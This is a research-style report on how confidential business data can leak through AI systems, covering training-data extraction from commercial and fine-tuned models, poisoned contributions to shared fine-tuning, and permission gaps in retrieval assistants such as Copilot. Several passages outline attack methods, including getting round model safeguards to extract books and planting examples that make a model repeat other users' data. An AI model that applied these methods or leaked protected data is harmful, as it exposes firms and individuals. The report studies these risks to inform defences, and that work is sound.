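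A consent form would not solve this for her either. She cannot judge whether a model will memorize the figure, and other landlords' data could still reveal what she is likely to pay. A rule that the vendor may use the file only for the firm's purposes would protect her better, and Article 28 and many business contracts already aim to provide that protection. Where a contract permits training but leaves the choice to a setting, the use of her data depends on the default and on whether an administrator checks it, and she has no access to the settings page.

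An American landlord would have less legal protection. The software recorded none of her conversations, so the wiretap claims that allowed Brewer's case to continue would not help her. California's privacy statute has covered employees and business contacts since 2023, but it applies mainly to larger companies and generally does not require them to ask her before using her data.

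## Experiments on what trained models reveal

Under the European board's opinion, whether a trained model counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. Researchers have measured that likelihood for several years, mostly using public text that they know a model trained on. Their results matter to the claim about defaults because a training setting determines only whether a firm's files enter the training data. What other people can later extract from the model depends on its size and how the vendor trains it, and customers have no setting for either.

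### How researchers measure extraction

To test whether training text can be extracted from a model, researchers take 100 tokens of the text and prompt the model with the first 50. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes, and 50 of them come to about 38 English words. The text counts as extracted if the model's output exactly matches the other 50 tokens. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common method in both research and companies' reports on new models.

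To test whether a model has stored the Leeds memo, a researcher would type roughly the first 38 words and see whether the model went on to list the eleven employees. The test requires a copy of the memo, so an outsider who had never seen it would find its contents harder to extract.

In the simplest version, the software always picks the token with the highest probability, so each prefix produces one output, which either matches the suffix or doesn't. Commercial assistants usually pick at random among the more likely tokens, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers can account for this by calculating *p*, the probability that one attempt reproduces the suffix. They get *p* by multiplying the probabilities the model gives each of the suffix's tokens in turn.

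One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.001 and someone makes 1,000 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

| Chance of success in one attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
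|---|---|---|---|
| 0.143 | 79% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The first row is a real case from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). Meta's Llama 1 13B reproduced one passage of *The Great Gatsby* about one time in seven. The simplest test missed it because the model's most likely output differed slightly from the book. The researchers count a passage as extractable if *p* is at least 0.001. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because to reach it over 50 tokens, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 0.87 on average.

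The formula gives the chance that the right text appears, but an attacker must also recognise it. A researcher can check each output against the original, while an outsider who made 1,000 attempts would have 1,000 different endings to the memo and no original to compare them with. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes how attackers of real systems therefore rank the outputs by signs that they were in the model's training data, such as an unusually high probability.

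### Early results

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted exact passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The passages included people's contact details, as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts. Later work, including a 2023 study by Carlini and others, found that extraction is more likely with larger models, longer prompts, and text that appears many times in the training data.

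Also in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, which showed that a commercial chatbot could leak it too. A simple, repetitive prompt made the chatbot stop answering in its usual style. The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so they compared the outputs with a large collection of text that the company had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

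*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. These averages are a poor guide to any particular document, because models memorize some texts almost completely and others not at all.

### Books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the first answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

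| Model | Did they have to bypass safeguards? | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of their other attempts yielded 10% of a book or less, and GPT-4.1 refused to go past the first chapter. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data, and none of the four models could continue it. The researchers told the companies about their results in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

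A famous novel is a poor stand-in for a memo, because it is copied and quoted all over the internet, whereas the Leeds memo might appear in the training data once. The experiment is better evidence that a vendor's filters may not stop a commercial model from reproducing text it has memorized.

The test also counts only long runs of copied words, which suits copyright law better than confidentiality. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it scored zero because it produced no long run of the book's words, but the output used the book's characters and followed its plot. Copyright mainly protects an author's wording, while the engineering firm needs to protect the facts in its memo. An accurate paraphrase of the closure plan would harm the firm as much as a copy.

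### Nearly exact copies

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much the exact-match rule misses. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers publish its training data, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in that data.

| What counted as extraction | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| The model's single likeliest output matches exactly | 0.61% |
| An exact match has a probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% |
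| A match with up to five tokens changed has a probability of at least 0.001 | 2.57% |

Using the broadest definition, the researchers found about four times as many passages as with the simplest test, and they describe even this count as a lower bound. They ran the same tests on 5,000 passages that people wrote after the model's training data ended, and the rates were close to zero.

Larger models memorized more. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the model with 7 billion weights to 4,324 in the one with 70 billion. A vendor that starts training a bigger model on its customers' data may therefore increase the risk that the data can be extracted, without changing a contract or a setting.

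### Comparing with text the model never saw

A model can also produce a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, if the sentence is easy to predict. In July 2026, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argued in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that reproducing a text is evidence of memorization only when the model reproduces it more readily than similar text outside its training data.

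The simplest illustration from Cooper and colleagues is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Models do this equally well with training text and new text, so success doesn't show that the passage was in the training data. A more serious example uses an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence. The method had worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues got it to work just as well on something a basketball player said in the 2026 NBA finals, long after the model's training.

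To measure the effect, the researchers matched 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from articles dated after that data. When the endings were ten tokens long, the model reproduced them exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the new ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore not due to memorization. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much stronger evidence of memorization than a short one.

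Other researchers have argued that extraction is unreliable evidence altogether, because models can complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of this text was in the data after all. One of their own comparison books, a recent *Hunger Games* novel, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and they had to remove the quotations before using it. They argue that extraction remains good evidence when the comparison text is clean. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another method, testing whether an ending stays likely after many unrelated openings. If it does, the ending is probably just a common phrase.

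The July study also distinguished what a model has memorized from what anyone could extract from it. The researchers measured memorization by comparing each of four books with a later book by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts would reliably produce only 12.3% of the book word for word. For some memorized passages, the chance of success on each attempt is around 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, an attacker would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of extracting one.

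Suppose a chatbot gives the correct maintenance price for the landlord in the Leeds memo. The price is only a few tokens long, so a model trained on many maintenance contracts could produce it by chance. To show a leak, the firm would have to ask about similar landlords whose contracts were not in the training data and find that the answers were much less accurate. A regulator applying the European board's test also cannot treat one failed attack as proof that a model is anonymous, since a different prompt might have worked.

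### Fine-tuning on private records

The experiments so far concern general models, where a single memo would be one of billions of training documents. Fine-tuning is closer to the case of private business data, because it uses a small dataset, often a few thousand records, and trains the model on it several times.

Developers can fine-tune a model in two main ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplied together, they give a correction for the whole block, but they hold only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The 16 is the add-on's rank, and a higher rank lets it store more information. LoRA costs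 less than full fine-tuning, so many firms use it.

A fully fine-tuned model can leak personal details from its training data. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added invented people, with email addresses, home cities and dates of birth, to medical and legal questions from Reddit, and fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the result. They then gave the model only a person's name and collected its 50 most likely answers for each detail.

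The correct email address was among the 50 guesses for 15.85% of people and the correct city for 15.74%, but the correct date of birth almost never appeared. With only five guesses, the email figure fell to 4.64%. Some of the correct email addresses may have been guessed from the person's name, which addresses often contain. The attack also requires access to the probabilities behind the model's answers, which many commercial products do not reveal. But knowing a little more about the person, such as their symptoms or legal dispute, could make the attack considerably more successful.

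In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used a form of LoRA to fine-tune models on real, private German hospital documents, including 26,306 discharge summaries. The models learned to write follow-up plans, which contained no patients' names, from documents that did contain them. The researchers then gave each model 50 tokens from a record, plus the first letter of the name that came next.

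Llama 3.2 1B produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after. Since the original model had not seen these private records, the first 25 were probably guesses from context, and only the increase points to memorization. Both totals covered just 15 different names. When the model was not given the first letter, it got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. The larger Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83 correct names before fine-tuning to 48 after. Fine-tuning on real records can therefore increase leakage, but the evidence from this study is mixed, and it assumes an attacker who already has most of the document.

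### Why studies of LoRA disagree

Wang and Li reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), suggesting that LoRA could help protect privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 samples from each model, and ran plagiarism software on the output. After full fine-tuning on data that repeated every paper 20 times, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50%. After LoRA, the software found almost no copying, even with the same repetition.

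Part of the difference comes from the prompts. Wang and Li gave their models no text from the training papers and looked at whatever came out, while Szep and colleagues supplied the words just before each name. The first test is like chatting with a shared model out of curiosity, and the second is closer to a former employee prompting it with the half of the Leeds memo they remember.

Model size also affects how much a model memorizes after LoRA. In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) used membership tests, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The score is the chance that a test ranks a training text above a text from outside the data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After LoRA, the score was between 0.48 and 0.49 for models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but 0.79 for Llama 2 7B. Wang and Li's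 GPT-2 models all fall in the range where LoRA appears harmless, and commercial models are usually much larger. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that another study found a score of about 0.77 after LoRA. Savine found that a higher LoRA rank also increases memorization, though by less and less as the rank rises.

A membership test can correctly identify a document as training data even when nobody could extract its text from the model. Membership reveals less than the text would, but it can still matter. For instance, if a dataset contains only customers in debt, confirming that someone's record is in it reveals that they are in debt.

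| Study | Method | What the tester supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furukawa and Oprea | Full, Qwen2.5 7B | A person's name | Correct email among 50 guesses for 15.85% |
| Wang and Li | Full, GPT-2 Small | Nothing from the training data | Over 50% paraphrased copying when every paper appeared 20 times |
| Wang and Li | LoRA, GPT-2 models | Nothing from the training data | Almost no copying |
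| Szep and colleagues | LoRA, Llama 3.2 1B | 50 tokens of the record and a first letter | 91 correct names, against 25 before fine-tuning |
| Hou and colleagues | LoRA, models up to 1.5 billion weights | The whole text | No better than chance |
| Hou and colleagues | LoRA, Llama 2 7B | The whole text | Membership score of 0.79 |

The length of training may matter as much as the method. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases, changing one condition at a time. Developers normally hold back some records to check progress, and can stop training when the model does best on them. Memorization kept rising past that point, until training had lasted about ten times as long. It was also higher with small datasets and with a high learning rate, which is how far each step changes the weights. When training stopped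 at the best point, model size had no consistent effect, so size may not explain the whole gap in the membership tests.

In one of their experiments, they gave each invented applicant a reference number, calculated by a rule from other details in the application. The models learned the rule when it was simple and memorized almost nothing, but when it was too hard to learn, they could improve only by storing each applicant's number. By the same logic, a model fine-tuned on the engineering firm's files could learn how the firm words its quotations without storing any of them, but it could learn a price that follows no pattern only by memorizing it.

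Stopping training early prevents much of the memorization but helps least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise ordinary text, which are often the most important details in a business file.

### How close the test data comes to business files

None of these experiments used real customer data from a business product. The hospital records are the nearest equivalent, since they are private documents that an organisation wrote in the course of its work. Researchers have also extracted personal details from models trained on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026). Those are real company emails, but they have been public for years, so a model may have seen them before fine-tuning. This makes it hard to tell how much the fine-tuning added. Most of the other studies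 used books, Wikipedia, scientific papers or invented people.

A vendor could run the test on its own models, because it has the training data and the probabilities. When GitHub reported on its training with Microsoft employees' data, it did not say whether the model could reveal one employee's code to another. Atlassian's public explanations do not give the size of its models, how long it trains them, or whether it uses LoRA. Without those details, an outsider cannot calculate the risk to a particular firm. The experiments can still indicate which of a vendor's safeguards address the causes of memorization.

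### What removing names prevents

De-identification software can delete only the categories of detail it is set to look for. If it removes every occurrence of a name, the model cannot learn the name from those files. This protects best against an attack that starts from a person's name, because the name no longer appears beside the other details.

Removing names from training data reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but does not necessarily end it, according to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). Removal software can miss a name, and the surrounding text can reveal one that was deleted. Researchers have reconstructed deleted names from context with high accuracy, according to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs*.

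Suppose a vendor removes the eleven names from the Leeds memo before training. The memo still includes the telltale line about the welder, the planned office closure, and the price a client pays for maintenance. Competitors could use that price without knowing anybody's name. De-identification protects people's identities, but most of a firm's trade secrets don't include anyone's name.

### What dropping rare phrases prevents

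The experiments support Atlassian's practice of dropping rare phrases from employees' searches and chats, because rare, unpredictable details are the ones a model has to store individually. A model cannot memorize a phrase that only one firm uses if that phrase never reaches its training data.

The filter does not cover in-app data, so a firm that contributes its pages and tasks relies on de-identification and whatever else Atlassian does to the text. A common phrase can also be sensitive. If staff at forty suppliers hear that a large client may be taken over and all search for the news, their search phrase may pass a frequency test while the deal is still secret.

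How often something appears is not a reliable guide to leakage either. In the German discharge summaries, a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. The model produced some of the most frequent names, which were in the documents' headers, only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

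A vendor could instead check the model's answers and block any that match training text. This would stop exact copies but can miss reworded ones. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in computer code, which can be worded in many ways and still do the same job. They selected functions (short units of a program) that contained meaningful logic, such as fixed business rules. They gave models the opening lines of each function, asked them to write the rest, and compared the results of running the original and the model's version on the same inputs. To rule out lucky guesses, they repeated the test on an earlier version of the model that had not trained on that code.

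The models reproduced the logic of between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions in different words. Comparing text alone would have missed over 90% of all the functions that the researchers identified by running the code. If an employer's code reaches GitHub through a personal account and calculates prices by a secret formula, a later user could receive that formula with every variable renamed, and a filter that looks for copied text would miss it.

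### What pooling customers' data prevents

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorize more from small datasets than from large ones. This partly supports another argument vendors can make, that one firm's data disappears among the data of thousands of others. A model trained on the files of 300,000 organisations should memorize less of each than a model fine-tuned on one firm's files alone. But anything the shared model does memorize could reach a competitor.

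A large pool of data may also do little to protect unusual records. In another experiment, the same researchers altered between 1% and 10% of 2,000 job applications to ask for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere else in the application. The models memorized these numbers even when training stopped at the best point, and the effect grew stronger as the unusual questions became rarer. A model could likewise memorize a closure plan that appears among thousands of routine maintenance tasks.

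Pooling data adds a risk that a private model does not have, because other contributors may be hostile. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on about 5,000 public mathematics questions and answers, which stood in for contributions from many users. They then added 50 examples designed to make the model repeat other people's questions. Nearly exact extraction of those questions rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% in another. The attacker needed only to contribute data and read the finished model's answers.

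The researchers tried several methods of finding the planted examples. The best scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means catching every planted example with no false alarms, and it missed most of them. Fifty examples would be a much smaller share of a large vendor's training data, and nobody has shown that the attack works at that scale. A vendor could also train with differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on each record's influence. Atlassian's promise to retrain its models after a customer opts out would help only from the date of the retraining, and could not retract answers the old model had already given.

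## Experiments and measurements on retrieval from company files

Unlike training, retrieval poses most of its risk inside the firm. How much a colleague can find depends on which files the software searches and how it checks who may open them.

### From a question to an answer

Retrieval starts before anybody asks anything. The software splits each document into passages and indexes them as lists of numbers, as Microsoft's did with the Leeds memo. When an employee types a question, the software looks for the passages with the most similar numbers. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, write this step as

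R(*q*, *D*) = the *k* documents in *D* closest to *q*,

where *q* is the question, *D* is the collection and *k* is a small number that the developer chooses. Those documents then go into the prompt with the question. Commercial products use other signals too. Microsoft combines the semantic index with keyword matching and adjusts results to the person asking.

The formula has no term for the person asking. A question about redundancy pay leads to the passage about redundancy pay, whoever types it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, add the missing condition. The software should give document *d* to user *u* only if

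relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is the lowest acceptable relevance score and P is the firm's access policy. Copilot's limit to files that the person asking may already view is a condition of this kind. If the firm has encrypted a file, that person also needs the right to view its encrypted content.

### A salary file and an old link

Suppose that in 2022 the engineering firm's payroll manager needed to send a salary spreadsheet to three directors, and emailed them a link that works for anyone in the organisation because that was quickest. A director forwarded the email to a mailing list. Forty people opened the spreadsheet before somebody noticed the mistake, and nobody deleted the link.

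Under Microsoft's rule, Copilot can use a salary file shared through an organisation-wide link to answer an employee's questions only after that employee has opened the link. Opening it makes SharePoint add the file to those shared with the employee. *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) describes a test of this rule. The writer shared a document about an invented camera, the Bunsen BX7, through an organisation-wide link. When queried from a second account, Copilot found nothing until that account had opened the link. It then listed the document as a source.

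The old link therefore exposes the salaries to the forty people who opened it. In 2026, one of them could ask Copilot what senior engineers earn and get colleagues' pay from a file they have forgotten opening. Any employee could get the same answer if the manager had saved the spreadsheet to a site open to the whole firm or shared it with Microsoft's "Everyone except external users" group. In either case, Copilot works within the permissions the firm has set, and nobody trains a model.

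### Defaults for sharing and searching

When someone shares a file in SharePoint, the dialog box preselects one type of link. The link can work for anyone who has it, people in the organisation, people who already have access, or named people. Administrators set this default for the whole firm or for one site, and employees can still pick another type that the firm allows. The University of Tsukuba's *Changing Default Values for Sharing in SharePoint and OneDrive* (2023) describes the university's switch from a default link that let anyone who had it edit the file to one that works only for people with existing access.

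In autumn 2026, Microsoft changed the default for its customers. It announced a single main link for each file and planned to finish introducing it by the end of November (Microsoft, 2026). The link opens the file only for people someone has added, unless the sender widens access. An administrator can make the link organisation-wide by default, but only site by site.

The new default protects only files that people share from now on. Old links keep working, and if an employee has access by several routes, the most permissive one applies, so the salary spreadsheet stays as exposed as before. Since spring 2026 administrators have been able to make organisation-wide links expire, but according to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*, the links do not expire by default.

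Vendors also decide which sources an assistant searches. Copilot has drawn on public posts in Viva Engage, Microsoft's internal social network, since May 2025, and on private ones since June 2026. It may therefore quote a post that someone wrote to a closed group in 2024 when it answers another member, although neither of them chose this. Connectors to another company's software add more sources, and the index then has to reproduce that software's permissions correctly as well as its own.

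A firm can limit the risk by introducing an assistant gradually. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a Microsoft guide (Minasyan, 2025), suggests an optional pilot with some staff and up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. An administrator can restrict the sites with Restricted SharePoint Search. This leaves other material within reach, including email, chats and files the user has viewed, so the forty people could still get the salary figures.

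Even when a whole site was set to be excluded from Copilot and ordinary search, files that someone had opened recently could still appear until an update in late July 2026 removed them from the results.

### How much oversharing there is

Minasyan attributes most oversharing inside firms to configuration and little to malice. The causes listed include sites open to the whole organisation, default links set to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match those of their site. Minasyan gives no figures for how common each cause is. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject, since Copilot comes with tools for finding and closing overshared sites and Microsoft recommends others from Purview, its data security product.

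Customers can check their own files with a Purview assessment, which runs every week on their 100 most active SharePoint sites and counts sensitive files and links that are open to everyone. The busiest sites are a poor sample, because a forgotten spreadsheet is more likely to be on a quiet one. In 2024, Microsoft also advised administrators to run 28-day reports on organisation-wide links, which would probably miss a link from 2022 that nobody has used since.

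### Searching without a permission check

Experiments give firmer numbers, but under artificial conditions. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues built search systems on two real collections, about 500,000 emails from Enron and 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. They connected these to three models, Llama 2 in two sizes and GPT-3.5, and sent each system 250 prompts. Each prompt contained random web text, to make the search fetch something, and a request to repeat whatever it fetched.

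GPT-3.5 repeated at least 20 consecutive tokens of an Enron email in response to 116 of the 250 prompts, and of a medical conversation in response to 115. The smaller Llama model did so for 54 prompts on the emails. When the researchers asked about particular diseases, GPT-3.5 repeated passages in response to 183 prompts. Summarizing the retrieved text before the model used it halved the leakage from random prompts but did little to reduce leakage from specific ones.

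These systems had no permissions, so anyone could search everything. A Copilot user who ran the same prompts would get only files they could already open. The results matter more for assistants that answer people who aren't allowed to read the sources, such as customer chatbots. A common defense for such assistants is to retrieve only documents that closely match the question. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), the attack still scored 24.6% on the researchers' measure of data recovery when the threshold for a match was strict enough to discard about half the relevant documents.

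Zeng and colleagues also found that a small model reproduced less of its training data when they added retrieved text to the prompts. Successful reconstructions fell from 213 to between 33 and 70 out of 1,000 attempts.

Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, measured how a permission check affects retrieval. They invented finance, engineering and legal departments with 100 documents each, then sent 300 questions in which someone from one department asked about another's documents. Without the check, 98% to 100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it none did.

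The experiment also included 90 prompts designed to get around the system's restrictions. Without the filter, between 62% and 80% of these retrieved forbidden text, and again none did with it. The filter works regardless of the prompt because the forbidden text never reaches the model. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to reply.

### Filtering before and after the search

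Software that checks permissions only after choosing the closest passages can miss others that the employee is allowed to open. Suppose it fetches the 25 closest passages and then discards those the employee may not open, and the employee can open one document in every hundred. If permission is unrelated to relevance, there is about a 78% chance (0.99 to the power of 25) that the software discards all 25 and the employee gets no answer, although passages they could open exist further down the ranking.

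Arceo and Narsing tested filtering after the search. With 100 stored passages, it found every relevant passage that belonged in the top five. With 50,000, it was still safe but found only 0.2% of them.

A database that applies the permission rule while it searches avoids the loss, and Arceo and Narsing recommend one for real deployments. Another solution is a separate index for each role, such as "nurse" or "finance", but this takes more storage. According to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), a passage open to *m* roles is stored *m* times, so a staff handbook that 20 departments share needs 20 copies.

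Filtering after the search also leaves more room for programming errors. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated realistic bugs in filters in the application's code, and 2 of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked data. When the filtering rule was inside the database, none did. At that rate, a firm whose staff ask 10,000 questions a day would have 20 leaks daily, but the rate depends entirely on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate.

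*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a far worse result for filtering after the search. In an experiment by Namboothiri, such filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks, but the two experiments probably count different things. Arceo and Narsing looked at the passages a search returned. According to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Namboothiri was concerned that forbidden text reaches an AI component, such as one that ranks results, before the check removes it. A firm may accept this if the component runs inside its own tenant, but object if another company runs it.

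*ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to filter by the employee's role and reached 85% accuracy on 389 invented queries. According to Liu and colleagues, it scored 0.89 on a measure that combines missed documents with false alarms, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

The survey also gives reason to discount the best results. Of its 118 studies, 108 reported that their protection worked, and in nearly all of them the inventors tested their own method. Many used encyclopedia articles and other public text that contained little worth protecting.

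### Telling the model to withhold

A developer can also give the model everything and instruct it to keep some of it confidential. This is the weakest of the three methods. The confidential text is already in the prompt, and whether the model reveals that text depends on how it weighs the instruction against the user's request, whereas a filter makes the same decision every time.

In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested 12 open models with a confidentiality instruction as their only safeguard. Indirect requests extracted protected records between 0% and 96% of the time.

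The instruction can also fail when nobody is attacking. For *CI-Work* (2026), Fu, Qin and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, wrote 125 imaginary office tasks in which an assistant had to pass information to a manager, colleague or outside partner. The assistant's sources normally held four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. The nine models tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, revealed at least one of the sensitive facts in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only about half of the facts the recipient needed.

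When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, its violation rate fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed facts it passed on also fell, from 93% to 81%. Asking it to be thorough, as a busy employee might, increased violations. Another model judged all the results and agreed with human reviewers 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

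Newer models do better when they have exact instructions. *SudoBench* (2026) gives models pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without information about who may do what, the two requests looked identical, and the models handled both correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. With that information, many still made mistakes. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones, and Sonnet 4.6 completed only 60% of authorised ones.

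The best evidence for relying on models to respect file permissions comes from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026). Given a checklist of what to verify, current models scored 97% to 100% on tasks where reading a file required permission. Without the checklist, they often opened the file before recognising that they needed permission. Models can therefore apply rules they are given, but a firm that has written down who may read each kind of file has already done most of the work of setting up a filter, which does not depend on the model.

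Checking a model's output for copied passages does not stop it from revealing protected information either. Liu and colleagues added a guard that removed any run of words matching a protected document, and exact copying fell to zero. A tester who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

| Control | Result in tests | Main drawback |
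|---|---|---|
| Database applies permissions during the search | No leaks in 1,000 simulated queries (*Beyond Similarity Search*) | Needs a database that supports it |
| Software filters after the search | No leaks in Arceo and Narsing's test, 0.2% with simulated bugs | Loses most relevant results in large collections |
| Language model judges the employee's role | 85% accuracy (*ARBITER*) | Less reliable than a fixed filter |
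| Instruction to the model | GPT-5 still revealed something in 21.3% of tasks (Fu and colleagues) | The model also leaves out information people need |

### Whether permissions decide

The experiments with filters are good evidence that file permissions determine exposure. When the same employee asked the same question, the system returned forbidden text in nearly every case without a permission rule and in no case with one. If so, switching off Copilot would only hide the firm's mistake with the salary file, because the forty employees could still open the file from an old email.

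*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested access control in an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 staff and patients. A person wrote down who could see what, and a fixed gate outside the model followed that policy for all 2,520 combinations of person and document. When language models wrote the access labels instead, the gate released between 9 and 64 documents to people the policy excluded and refused between 26 and 100 legitimate requests.

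The models matched the human sensitivity label for 78% to 86% of documents. They were much worse at listing who should have access, and one model's lists matched for only 23%. When the researchers repeated the same labelling request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. A spreadsheet's contents can show that it lists salaries, but not whether the finance director's assistant may read it, so someone at the firm has to decide.

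The view accounts less well for the effort of finding a file. An overshared document that nobody knows about does little harm, and an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language makes it much easier to find. Minasyan concedes this in describing permission gaps as "amplified" by Copilot. Ordinary search has the same permissions and could also have found the spreadsheet, so the assistant may make little difference for a file with an obvious name. None of these experiments compares how often employees find overshared files with and without an assistant.

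Permissions also cannot prevent a leak when the person using the AI has access to a file and the recipient of its output does not. Suppose the operations manager asks Copilot to draft a reply to the landlord about next year's maintenance. The manager wrote the Leeds memo, so Copilot can use it, and the draft could mention the closure. If the manager sends the draft without noticing, the landlord learns of the closure even though every permission is correct. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that software should check the permissions of everyone in a conversation. Software faults can also defeat correct permissions, as with the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot.

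File permissions also have defaults. The payroll manager never decided that the whole firm should be able to open the salaries, and may have just accepted the link that the dialog box offered. If most employees do the same, the default determines who can open a file, and therefore what the assistant can reveal.

Microsoft's new main link makes this testable in firms whose preselected link used to give the whole organisation access. The proportion of newly shared files that were open to the whole organisation before the change gives *p*(on), and the proportion afterwards gives *p*(off). The employees and their work are the same in both periods. However, Microsoft redesigned the rest of the sharing dialog at the same time, so any effect of the new layout would be counted as an effect of the default.

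## Reported leaks of business data through AI tools

Most experiments on training and retrieval use invented departments, old company emails or famous novels. Incident reports cover real firms and their files, but only when someone noticed a problem and made it public. Ten cases from early 2023 to October 2026 have enough public detail to show roughly who could have seen the data and why. Four of them date from the second half of 2026.

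### Staff at Amazon and Samsung

Weeks after ChatGPT's release, an Amazon lawyer warned staff in an internal Slack channel not to give it confidential information, including code they were working on. Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the message. The lawyer wrote that OpenAI might train ChatGPT on what employees typed, and that there had already been "instances where its output closely matches existing material". The only control was a pop-up on work devices warning that Amazon's security team might not have approved the site, and employees could dismiss it with one click.

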